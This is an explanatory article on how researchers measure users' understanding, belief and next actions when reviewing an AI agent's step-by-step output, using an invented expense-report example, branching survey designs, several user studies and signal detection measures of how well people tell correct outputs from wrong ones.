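# Measuring whether users understand an AI system's output at each step of a task, and how that understanding affects what they do next

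## What is measured: understanding, belief and the next action

People now give AI systems work that takes several steps, such as reading a set of files, extracting figures from them and writing a summary. At each step the system produces an output, which may be an answer, code, a plan or a report of its actions, and the user decides what to do about it. Researchers in human-computer interaction and in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, study how users reach that decision. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) places the decision at the end of a short cycle in which the user gives the system an input, the system acts on it, and the user assesses the output and chooses what to do next.

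Four quantities matter at that last point: how well the user understands the output, whether the user believes it is correct, whether it is actually correct, and what the user does next. The researcher judges actual correctness by a standard that the user may not have. The user can then use the output, check it, correct it, ask again, do the work unaided or stop. Researchers have to measure each quantity separately because understanding often does not lead to an accurate belief, or an accurate belief to a sensible action.

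### An expense report in four steps

In an invented example, an office worker returns from Zurich and asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, to prepare her expense report. The agent works in four steps: it reads the receipts, converts the foreign amounts into dollars, sorts the expenses by category and adds them up. The worker spent 600 francs on a hotel and 200 francs on meals, all on one day, and $300 on travel at home. Her employer requires the exchange rate for the day of purchase, when a franc was worth $1.10. The agent's only mistake is at step two, where it uses the rate for the day it prepares the report, $1.15. Its total is therefore $1,220 instead of $1,180.

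The worker may read step two closely, explain to a colleague exactly which rate the agent used, and still think the result is correct because she has never read the employer's rule. In one sense she understands the answer, but she believes it even though it is wrong. Now suppose the agent had used the right rate, $1.10. She remembers seeing $1.15 that morning and cannot tell where $1.10 came from, so she distrusts the correct answer and changes it.

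In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review finished runs that each contained a known error. In one run, the agent screened three CVs for a job open only to candidates based in Europe and treated a fictional place as European. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final sheet, one of them a "fit", and assumed that the run had worked. The participant compared this to accepting the summary on a bank statement without going through the entries.

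In mathematics, people can have good reason to believe a proof is correct while understanding little of it. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof are correct, and said they looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas". Alpöge had released no paper in ordinary language with the code, and mathematicians were struggling to follow it, as Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

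### Three senses of "understanding"

The worker can know what the output says, for example that the trip cost $1,220, of which $690 was for the hotel. She can know how the agent produced it, including that it used the rate for the day of the report. Or she can know why it is right or wrong, in this case that the rule requires a different day's rate. She can learn the $690 figure by reading the report. To learn which rate the agent used, she needs some record of its steps. To see that the rate is wrong, she needs the employer's rule, which appears nowhere in the agent's work.

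Wu and colleagues measured several of these in one study. Participants listed the agent's main steps, answered set questions about how the run had gone, rated their own understanding from 1 to 5, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. In half of the 46 sessions, they had only the chat with the agent and its results. In the other half, they could also open a diagram of the steps. With the diagram, they recalled 94% of the main steps, compared with 78% without it, and answered 82% of the questions about the run correctly, compared with 57%. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

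Knowing how the agent worked therefore seems to help people judge whether it was right, but only for some errors. In one task, the prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles. The diagram showed the swap, and correct judgements rose from 1 of 6 sessions to 5 of 6. In the CV task, they rose only from 2 of 6 to 3 of 6, because the sequence of steps doesn't show that a place is fictional. These figures are rough, with five or six sessions in each group, but the pattern makes sense.

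*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) measured understanding by asking people to explain, in their own words, what an agent had done and why. Sixteen participants worked once with a spreadsheet agent that paused after every step and once with an agent that delivered the finished sheet, and gave an explanation after each task. The researchers counted each mention of a step or result, a reason for a change, a formula, a particular cell or value, or a place where the agent went wrong. Explanations averaged 4.38 such mentions with the pausing agent and 2.94 with the other. Yet participants completed about the same share of the task with both, 53% and 50%. Perhaps the extra understanding was not the kind the task required. People who talk more also tend to score higher on this count, and 16 participants are too few to rule out a real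 difference in task completion.

Understanding can also include being able to do something. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish comprehension ("knowing that") from enabledness ("knowing how"). Each can be shallow or deep. In one example, a short program prints the song "99 bottles". A person with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, and one with deep comprehension may also notice that it will print "1 bottles". A person with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, and one with deep enabledness can fix the faulty line. The office worker needs both comprehension and enabledness. If she knows that the rate is wrong but not how to make the agent redo step two, her understanding will not be enough to produce a correct report.

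### Verifying an output, understanding it, and understanding the model

Terry and colleagues divide the user's assessment into verifying that the output meets the user's objective and understanding the output itself. They treat understanding as the much stronger requirement. The Riemann proof supports this, since computers verified it within a day but the explanation has yet to come. Verification can also be hard. Terry and colleagues recall that twelve referees spent four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it.

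Understanding is a stronger requirement than verification only if it means knowing why an output is right. The worker who can recount step two but has never seen the employer's rule knows what the output says and how the agent made it, but she has not verified it. An accountant who recalculates the conversions from the receipts can verify the total without knowing what the agent did.

Much research on explainable AI measures whether people understand the model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) examined 32 papers that tested people's understanding and used three functions to classify their measures. For an input *X*, *f*(*X*) is the true answer and *g*(*X*) is the model's answer. The error *z*(*X*) is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. A person has an approximation of each function, which the paper writes as *f*ᴴ, *g*ᴴ and *z*ᴴ. Actual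 correctness corresponds to *z*, and belief in correctness to *z*ᴴ.

Studies of model understanding try to measure *g*ᴴ. Researchers may show participants the profile of a criminal defendant and ask what the model will predict about reoffending, or which feature influenced the model most. A participant could answer every such question correctly and still not know whether the prediction is true. Chen and colleagues argue formally that explanations derived from the model can improve *g*ᴴ, but cannot improve *f*ᴴ or *z*ᴴ unless the person brings some relevant knowledge of the task. In the expense report, that knowledge is the employer's rule. The worker might learn that the agent always uses the current day's rate, and so predict every conversion it will make, without suspecting that any of them is wrong. She also doesn't need to know what happens inside the model's neural network to see which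 date it used.

### The next action

Whether an action is a good one depends on actual correctness, which the user usually does not know when choosing.

| Next action | If the output is right | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use it | Good | Bad; it is over-reliance if the user could have rejected or corrected the output |
| Check it | Costs time, and is worth it where an error would be expensive | Good, if the check reaches the fault |
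| Correct it | Bad: the change introduces an error | Good, if the correction is itself right |
| Ask again | Mostly wasted, and may replace a right answer with a wrong one | Good if the new request names the fault; the same request may bring the same error |
| Do the work unaided | Gives up useful help | Good, if the user can do it better |
| Stop | Leaves sound work unused | Good if an error would do harm and the user has no remedy |

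Unlike the other actions, checking makes sense before the user knows which column applies, and people do seem to start with it. In a study in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), eight people each took an agent through five tasks. In all 40 trials, they compared the final result with what they had expected. In 35 they then looked for the faulty step, and in 33 they told the agent how to correct it. Some preferred to download the file and fix it themselves.

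The list of actions is longer outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) drew on interviews with nine doctors and five teachers to catalogue 60 actions they would take in response to an AI system, such as telephoning a pharmacist or talking to another teacher. Most of these fit in the table, usually as ways of checking. But the paper also counts changes of mind as actions. One doctor, asked what they would do with a piece of information, said they would trust the application more, and conceded that this was "not an active verb". For measurement, it is better to record such a change as belief, because researchers can't find out whether belief affected action if both are in the same category.

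The same interviews support separating an action from its result. In the researchers' example, an AI system recommends 30 mg of penicillin, the doctor prescribes 50 mg, and the patient's pain eases. The patient's relief does not show whether the doctor was right to change the dose.

### Why the total does not show where understanding failed

Suppose the worker submits the report and the accounts department finds it $40 too high. A researcher who has only the total cannot tell why the worker submitted the wrong amount. She may never have opened step two. She may have read the converted amounts and missed the date, or noticed the date without knowing the rule. Or she may have understood all of it and decided $40 was too little to argue about. A more visible date would help if she missed it, and a reminder would help if she didn't know the rule, but no explanation would help if she had already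 understood the error. A correct total would not show that she understood the steps either, since people can approve a correct figure without reading any of them.

The worker herself can't tell much from the total either. It is a plausible sum for the trip, and it matches the category lines above it because the agent sorted and added correctly. Sabouri and colleagues argue that this is true of agents' errors in general: users can see them at the step where they occur, but not in the finished result. The hardest task in the study by Wu and colleagues fits that account. The agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a sheet, but it read the existing ones, failed to use them as a filter, and added everything. None of the five participants who had only the chat and the results caught the error, while two of the six who had the diagram did.

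Across all the tasks, participants who inspected only the final output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, judged correctly in 17 of 23. Participants chose how to check, so part of the difference may be because more careful people chose to compare sources.

Even users who notice that something is wrong may look for the error in the wrong place. In *When Should Users Check?*, the agent continued after its first mistake, and some participants overlooked that mistake because they expected the agent to correct it later.

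Studies that keep only the finished work also don't show how the user and the model produced it. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluations at Work* that field experiments on AI usually have this limitation. In their own study, they divided a financial valuation into subtasks and analysed the exchange between user and model turn by turn.

### Kinds of evidence

In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the designs of more than 100 papers and found no common framework for choosing tasks or measures, which makes results hard to compare. It helps to ask which of the four quantities each study's evidence can support conclusions about.

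Self-report is the most direct way to measure belief. The researcher asks the worker whether she thinks the conversion is right, and can base the next question on her answer. Self-report is a less reliable measure of understanding. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants who had only the chat rated their understanding at 3.88 out of 5 on average, but misjudged more than two thirds of the runs. In a test, the researcher instead asks a question to which the researcher already knows the answer, such as which day's exchange rate the agent used. A probe is a self-report or test question asked during the task, for example just after step two, while the worker still has the conversion in front of her. The interruption may make her look at the date more carefully than she otherwise would.

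To find out whether understanding changes the next action, researchers need an experiment. They could show the date of the exchange rate to a random half of a group of workers, hide it from the rest, and count how many in each half correct step two. Observing people doing their own work, through screen recordings or logs, captures what they do without interference from a researcher's questions, but researchers have to infer the reasons. A log can record that the worker opened step two, stayed for four seconds and moved on. She might have missed the date, or seen it and thought it was fine.

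## Questions that branch on whether the user thinks the output is correct

A researcher who wants to know why the office worker moved on from step two can ask her, "Did you understand this step?" Her answer is hard to interpret without also knowing whether she thinks the conversion is right. If she thinks it is right, a "yes" probably means that she can see why, but if she thinks it is wrong, a "yes" probably means that she has found the mistake. A "no" could mean that she accepted figures she couldn't follow or that she suspected a mistake she couldn't find.

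A conditional question first asks users whether they think the output is correct. Their answers sort them into three groups, or branches, and the researcher asks each group different follow-up questions. Users who say yes are asked whether they can see why it is correct and what they will do with it. Users who say no are asked what is wrong, where the error is and what they will do about it. Users who are unsure get their own questions.

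A study can also ask whether the output is correct without asking a follow-up question that depends on the answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), participants judged 17 proposed answers to maths problems as correct or incorrect and, for some of them, rated how helpful the AI's justification had been. Researchers can count correct judgements from these responses, but they can't tell whether a participant found the faulty line or guessed. A participant who guesses between two options will be right about half the time.

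### Wording the three branches

For step two of the expense report, the opening question could be "Are these the right dollar amounts to claim?", with the answers "yes", "no" and "not sure". The follow-ups could then read:

| Answer | About understanding | About the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Can you see why they are right? If so, please explain." | "What will you do with them now?" |
| No | "What is wrong?" "Where is the mistake?" | "What will you do about it?" |
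| Not sure | "What makes you unsure?" "What would you need to know to decide?" | "What will you do now?" |

The opening question is about the amounts to claim because "Is the conversion correct?" has two reasonable answers. The agent multiplied correctly, but by a rate the employer doesn't allow. If the researcher doesn't specify what "correct" means, the "yes" branch will include some people who meant only that the multiplication was right. The question is also about this step rather than the agent in general, since the worker may think highly of the agent and still reject its conversion.

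"Can you see why they are right?" lets users answer "no". People often have good grounds for believing something they can't explain, as mathematicians do with the computer-checked proof of the four color theorem. Asking "Why are they right?" would push users to invent a reason. "Where is the mistake?" also needs the option "I can't tell", since the worker may distrust $690 only because it seems a lot for the hotel.

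Users should get the same list of next actions in every branch: use the amounts, check them, correct them, ask the agent again, do the conversion themselves, or stop. Some people will think the amounts are wrong but submit them anyway, because $40 across the hotel and meals is not worth arguing over. Others will think the amounts are right but still check them. The researcher can identify both groups only if every branch includes those options.

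Every user should also get the same test question, such as which day's exchange rate the agent used. The follow-ups about understanding differ between branches, so a researcher can't use them to compare how well users in each branch understood the step.

"Not sure" needs its own branch because the follow-up questions for "yes" and "no" don't suit a user who hasn't decided. She can't explain why the amounts are right or point to a mistake. If she has to choose, she may say yes because nothing looks wrong, or no out of caution, and the researcher will then attribute her next action to a belief she doesn't hold. An unsure user also has good reason to check the output, so counting her as a "yes" would make users who think it's correct look more careful than they are. Her reasons for being unsure are also useful, because a reminder of the rule would help if she says "I don't know which rate my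 employer wants" but not if she says "I haven't looked yet."

### A worked example with 200 people

Suppose 100 people see step two with the wrong rate, $1.15. Sixty believe the amounts, 30 do not, and 10 are unsure. Everyone then takes a short comprehension test on how the agent converted the francs. These figures are invented:

| Belief about the wrong output | Test | People | What they do next |
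|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Pass | 15 | 6 use it unchecked |
| Right | Fail | 45 | 36 use it unchecked |
| Wrong | Pass | 20 | 16 fix the exact error |
| Wrong | Fail | 10 | 9 only ask again or give up |
| Not sure | – | 10 | – |

Among people who believe the output, those who fail the test use it unchecked 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who pass. Some who pass still use it unchecked because the test covers what the agent did but not the employer's rule. Among people who think the output is wrong, nine of the ten who fail the test only ask again or give up, while 16 of the 20 who pass fix the error.

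Suppose the researcher never asked whether people believed the output. Leaving out the ten who were unsure, 55 people failed the test and 35 passed. Of the 55, 36 (65%) used the output unchecked and nine (16%) asked again or gave up. The researcher would naturally conclude that people who don't understand a step tend to accept it, and would add a warning to check the amounts. The warning might help the 45 who believed the output, but it would not help the ten who already distrusted it and needed help finding the mistake. Nearly everyone who distrusts the output and can't say what the agent did asks again or gives up, but this response looks uncommon in the combined figures.

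People also pass less often in the branch for those who believe the output (25%) than in the branch for those who don't (67%). Noticing the rate may have made people doubt the amounts, or people who already had doubts may have read more closely. The figures fit either explanation because each person's own answer determined their branch.

Another 100 people see the same step with the correct rate, $1.10. Eighty believe it, 12 do not and 8 are unsure. Since 12 people reject a correct conversion, some of the 30 who rejected the wrong one may also have been suspicious for no good reason. If the study showed only wrong outputs, a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The 18-point difference between the groups is a better guide to how well people can tell the two outputs apart than the 30 rejections alone.

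The "no" branch also needs different scoring here because the output is correct. Any mistake the 12 people name isn't real, and any correction they make introduces an error.

Across both groups, 42 people reject the output, and 30 of them (71%) are right to. That percentage depends on half of the outputs being wrong. If the agent got one conversion in ten wrong and people reacted at the same rates, then in 1,000 conversions they would reject 30 of the 100 wrong ones and 108 of the 900 correct ones, so only 22% of their rejections would be justified. Researchers who show many wrong outputs to have enough errors to study should not expect the same share of rejections to be justified at work.

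### Following up a "no"

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, studied what people can say about an error after they have noticed it. They recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them solutions that GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, had written to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering. The solutions came in six formats:

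- a direct answer
- step-by-step reasoning
- several separate attempts with a majority vote
- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of smaller problems solved in order
- a general template applied to the problem

The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Each participant judged a single problem in all six formats, some with errors. The question opened with "If you believe there is an error in this reasoning" and asked which step most likely contained it. Participants could name a step or choose "No error" or "I cannot determine". Only those who named a step were then asked what type of error it was and whether it affected the final answer.

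Participants gave three judgements for the majority-vote format and one for each of the others, which makes 400 in total. Of these, 173 concerned solutions with a planted error. Adding up the results for all six formats shows how much the follow-ups reveal:

| Judgements of solutions with an error | Number | Share of 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the solution | 163 | 94% |
| Named the right step | 109 | 63% |
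| Also chose the right type of error | 43 | 25% |

If the study had asked only the opening question, it would have reported that people caught nearly every error. But in over a third of cases, they could not have told the model which step to redo.

The drop from 109 to 43 probably exaggerates how little people understood. The answer options included an incorrect calculation, an incorrect assumption and an incorrect fact, rule or formula. Someone who sees a step use 12 where the problem gives 15 could reasonably choose any of these. In the format with a plan, participants named the right step 12 times but never chose the right error type, which suggests a problem with the labels. An open question, "What is wrong?", would avoid this, although someone would have to score the answers.

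Lim and colleagues had no separate branch for participants who were unsure. They counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an error and asked those participants nothing more. Ten of the 163 flags were "I cannot determine" answers. The same rule applied to correct solutions, where participants raised 32 false alarms in 227 judgements. Those false alarms include both participants who pointed to an error that wasn't there and participants who made no mistake but admitted they couldn't tell.

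Participants did best with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When they named a step as the error in a faulty solution, they were right in 21 of 22 cases, and they raised 2 false alarms in 26 correct solutions. With the plan format, they named the right step in 12 of 21 cases and raised 5 false alarms in 26 correct solutions. Yet 13 of 50 participants chose the plan format as the most helpful overall, more than chose any other format.

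Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that help them less. That seems right for the plan, but the evidence is weaker for the series of smaller problems. Participants most often picked this format as the easiest for seeing where reasoning went wrong, and they did name the right step in 19 of 21 cases. It had the highest rate of false alarms, but the difference from step-by-step reasoning was only three judgements (5 in 24 against 2 in 26).

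Naming the step is useful mainly because the user can then do something about it. Lim and colleagues asked participants how far they would rely on the reasoning and whether they would verify it, but these questions were about a different problem from the one with planted errors. So the answers can't show whether people who found an error would have acted on it.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked participants who rejected an answer to help the model correct it. In the online experiment, 80 people each checked four maths word problems, two that the model Llama 3.3 had solved correctly and two that it had got wrong. If a participant accepted the answer, the next problem appeared. If not, the participant wrote feedback at the step with the mistake, the model redid the solution from there, and the participant judged the new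 version. The experiment could therefore record both whether people attempted a correction and whether it worked.

The study compared two ways of presenting the solution. One group of 37 saw it divided into self-contained steps, with links to the earlier results that each step used. The other 43 saw ordinary step-by-step text.

| Average result | Linked steps | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
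| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| First answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers put right through feedback | 36% | 60% |

People rated the linked steps as more useful and easier to use, and these differences were statistically significant. There was no statistically significant difference in how well people judged or corrected the answers. Guessing would have produced 50% correct judgements, so neither group did very well.

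The correction figures cover only 13 participants with linked steps and 24 with ordinary text, because the rest never recognised a mistake in a wrong answer and so had none to correct. This will happen in any study that asks about errors only when the user says the output is wrong. The harder an error is to notice, the fewer people reach the questions about it, and those who do are probably better than average at finding errors.

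Schröppel's design may also have encouraged people to accept answers. Participants who said "correct" went straight to the next problem, while those who said "incorrect" had to find the wrong step, write feedback and judge the solution again. Anyone who noticed this had a reason to accept an answer they doubted. A bonus for the top quarter of performers gave participants a reason not to, and the results don't show which incentive was stronger. The wordings for the expense report reduce the incentive to accept answers because users have about the same amount to answer in every branch.

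### Following up a "yes"

Neither experiment asked people any further questions after they accepted an output. In the worked example, a researcher who did the same would learn nothing more about the 60 people who believed the wrong amounts, including the 42 who used them without checking.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) asked people who had used ChatGPT on a problem whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. The second question covers one possible reason for answering "yes" to the first. The researchers surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute of technology in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Each wave used the same four problems: working out 20% of 150, identifying a right angle in a triangle, finding a probability over two dependent draws, and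 maximising a profit under constraints. The researchers marked the submitted answers themselves.

From these percentages they calculated two gaps. The belief-performance gap is the share who thought the solution was correct minus the share of answers that were correct. The proof-belief gap is the share who said they could prove it minus the share who thought it was correct, so a negative number means that more people believed the solution than thought they could prove it. For the three harder problems, the results were:

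| Problem | Wave | Think it is correct | Can prove it | Actually correct | Belief-performance gap | Proof-belief gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 88.9% | 94.4% | 85.0% | +3.9 | +5.5 |
| Triangle | 2 | 92.3% | 81.8% | 95.5% | −3.2 | −10.5 |
| Triangle | 3 | 93.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% | +12.8 | −12.8 |
| Probability | 1 | 92.9% | 70.6% | 65.0% | +27.9 | −22.3 |
| Probability | 2 | 78.9% | 62.5% | 55.0% | +23.9 | −16.4 |
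| Probability | 3 | 88.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% | +21.5 | −16.8 |
| Profit | 1 | 63.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | +13.6 | +3.1 |
| Profit | 2 | 81.3% | 63.6% | 46.7% | +34.6 | −17.7 |
| Profit | 3 | 93.8% | 80.0% | 47.8% | +46.0 | −13.8 |

The paper's abstract gives gaps of +34.6 and −13.8 for the most complex problems. Both belong to the profit problem, but they come from different waves, and neither is the largest of its kind. The largest belief-performance gap is +46.0, for the profit problem in wave 3. The widest proof-belief gap is −22.3, for the probability problem in wave 1. (The paper's summary table prints 13.0% correct and a gap of +80.8 for the profit problem in wave 3. The underlying count is 11 correct answers out of 23, which gives 47.8% and +46.0.)

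Over the six months, the belief-performance gap widened for the profit problem, but both gaps narrowed for the probability problem. Hümmer and colleagues nevertheless describe both gaps as widening.

Individual overconfidence is also hard to judge, because the columns describe different people. The questions about belief and proof were meant for ChatGPT users, while the share of correct answers covers everyone who submitted an answer. In wave 3, 14 of 22 respondents said they had asked ChatGPT about the profit problem. If those 14 did better than the others, they were less overconfident than the 46-point gap suggests. Some people who hadn't asked ChatGPT also seem to have answered the questions meant for users. In wave 1, nobody asked ChatGPT for 20% of 150, yet the paper reports how many people thought that solution was correct.

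Two of the proof-belief gaps are positive, meaning that a larger share said they could prove the solution than thought it was correct. That makes little sense if the same people answered both questions. A stricter branch would have avoided this by asking only those who thought the solution was correct whether they could prove it. It would also have given the most important number here, the share of believers who can't support their belief. The published percentages for the profit problem in wave 3 show only that between 13.8% and 20% of respondents believed the solution without being able to prove it, and this range assumes that the same people answered both questions.

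Even a well-enforced version would record only what people think they can prove. In that wave, 80% said they could prove a solution, but fewer than half of the submitted answers were correct, so some people probably believed they could prove a wrong answer. Asking people to explain why the output is right, as in the expense report wording, gives the researcher an explanation to grade.

### Asking everyone about both cases

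In a branching design, each person answers for only one case, so the worker who believes the conversion is correct never says what she would have done if she had thought it was wrong. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked everyone about both cases, but the questions were about later beliefs rather than the next action.

The 240 participants did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. A simulated AI assistant was right 30% of the time in the grammar task, 60% in the travel task and 90% in the picture task. Before each task, participants estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be correct. They then made two estimates for the answer after that, one imagining that the AI had got the next answer right and one imagining that it had got it wrong.

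The two hypothetical estimates show how firmly a person holds the original one. Suppose a participant starts at 60%, would rise to 64% after a correct answer, and would fall to 54% after an incorrect one. The researchers model a belief as a tally of imagined past answers, *α* correct and *β* incorrect, so the starting estimate is *α*/(*α* + *β*). One more correct answer makes it (*α* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1), and one more incorrect answer makes it *α*/(*α* + *β* + 1). The difference between these is 1/(*α* + *β* + 1), which is 0.10 in this example. So *α* + *β* is 9, and the participant is treating a first impression as if it rested on nine earlier answers. If the two estimates were only two points apart, the tally would be 49, and a single mistake by the AI would barely lower the participant's estimate.

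Biswas and colleagues used this to calculate how much each participant should change their estimate after each round, and compared it with what participants did. Estimates moved in the right direction, but by only about half the calculated amount (0.52). They interpret this as caution in learning from evidence, which fits a lot of earlier research on belief. It may also mean that hypothetical questions overstate how much people will react to the AI's answers. Careless or noisy predictions would also lower the figure.

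Some predictions were unusable, for instance because a participant expected to think better of the AI after a mistake than after a correct answer. The strictest check left 3,430 changes of belief to analyse. When the researchers instead filled in standard values for predictions that failed the checks, they had 6,560, and the result was similar (0.47 to 0.49). The finding therefore doesn't depend on which answers they kept, but many participants evidently struggled with the questions.

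In every round, participants also chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. Each additional 10 points of belief in the AI's accuracy went with roughly 17% to 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer. Participants chose before seeing the AI's answer, so their belief was an expectation about the system, not a judgement of a particular output.

Participants carried their expectations from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task 10 points more confident in the AI started the next one about 3 points higher. If the same happens between steps within a task, the worker's answer about step two will partly reflect how well she thought the agent read her receipts in step one.

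Researchers could adapt the method to the next action by asking everyone two questions: "Suppose these amounts are right. What would you do now?" and "Suppose they are wrong. What would you do now?" They could then compare the same person's plans in both cases, instead of comparing people who believe the amounts with people who don't. People may not follow the plans they describe. Being asked to suppose that the amounts are wrong may also prompt the worker to look for a mistake, so researchers should ask these questions after she has chosen her own next action.

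## What answers split by belief can and cannot show

A researcher who has asked the branching questions can group people by whether they believed the output, whether they passed a test on it and whether it was correct, then count what each group did next. In the invented study of the expense agent, 36 of the 42 people who believed the wrong amounts and used them unchecked had failed the test, so the employer knows who is letting the error through. The count is sound as a description, but it doesn't show whether teaching those 36 how the agent converts francs would make them check. People who pass the test may just be more careful, and careful people may check more regardless of what they know.

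The share of believed outputs that are wrong depends on how often the AI makes mistakes, as does the share of rejections that are justified. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls the share of believed outputs that are wrong false trust. In that study, explanations increased the share of answers that participants judged correct, and false trust was lowest when the explanation gave both the merits and demerits of an answer. Comparing false trust between groups is fair if every group sees the same mix of right and wrong answers.

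### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards belief

Someone who believes 80% of an AI system's correct outputs may be recognising good work, or may believe nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

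The theory assumes that each output gives the user an impression of how right it looks. Correct outputs look more right on average, but the impressions overlap. In the simplest version, the impressions of correct and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of the same width, and the user believes every output whose impression is above some cutoff. The calculation needs three symbols:

- *H*, the hit rate, is the share of correct outputs that people believe, here 0.80.
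- *F*, the false-alarm rate, is the share of wrong outputs that people believe, here 0.60.
- *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it, in standard deviations from the centre. So *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.80) is 0.84.

The ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones is *d*′ ("d-prime"), and the tendency to believe or doubt is *c*, the criterion:

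*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] = −½(0.84 + 0.25) = −0.55

*d*′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. When *d*′ is zero, people can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones. *c* is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the cutoff. Here the cutoff is 0.55 below the midpoint, so people believe many outputs that look more wrong than right.

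People with the same *d*′ can behave very differently:

| Cutoff | Believe correct outputs | Believe wrong outputs | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards belief | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Neutral | 62% | 38% | 0.59 | 0 |
| Leans towards doubt | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | +0.55 |

A warning on every step might move people from the top row to the bottom row. Belief in wrong outputs would fall from 60% to 20%, but people would also reject 60% of the correct outputs and be no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

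*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports an experiment in which changing an AI's messages improved how well people could tell its correct actions from its wrong ones. The task was a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which piece to place but can't see what it does. The researchers showed 210 people recorded turns and asked how they would respond. People who saw the AI's original messages accepted 79% of correct placements and 78% of wrong ones, which gives a *d*′ of 0.03 and a *c* of −0.79. Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong placements. This group accepted 74% of correct placements and 36% of wrong ones, so *d*′ rose to 1.00 and *c* moved to −0.14.

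But the researchers had added the doubts to placements they knew were wrong. When they added doubts where the model's own estimates were uncertain, people deferred to them without making better decisions. So *d*′ measures how well people can tell correct output from incorrect output with the information in front of them. A high value may come from a reliable warning rather than any understanding of the task.

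Leaning towards belief can be the best choice. If believing a wrong output does as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the best cutoff is *c* = ln(share wrong ÷ share correct) ÷ *d*′, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a *d*′ of 0.59, the best cutoff is −0.55 for an agent that is right 58% of the time. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, it is −3.7, which means believing almost every output. But if believing a wrong output does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the best cutoff for that second agent is neutral (*c* = 0).

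People can also doubt an AI too much. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements of fake videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a *d*′ of 0.43 and a *c* of +0.63. Yet the AI was right in roughly 60% of the disagreements. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, so people would have done better by taking more of its advice, even without getting better at telling when it was right.

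The way "not sure" answers are counted can change the result. The figures above count people who gave that answer as not believing the output. Leaving them out of the expense-report data raises *d*′ from 0.59 to 0.69 and moves *c* from −0.55 to −0.78. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people judged whether their teammates were human, left out "not sure" answers and reported them separately. Researchers should probably calculate *d*′ and *c* both ways, because the display can change who is unsure. In one study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice declined to answer 36% of the time. People who could ask an AI declined far less often, although they were just as free to decline.

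Averaging people's rates before calculating *d*′ can understate their ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Suppose one user believes 84% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, and another believes 50% and 16%. Each has a *d*′ of 1.0, but their average rates, 67% and 33%, give only 0.88. Calculating *d*′ for each person avoids this but requires many judgements from each. With only a few, someone may well believe every correct output, and their *d*′ can't be calculated because *z*(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of outputs believed and 1 to the total, so 5 out of 5 becomes 5.5 out of 6.

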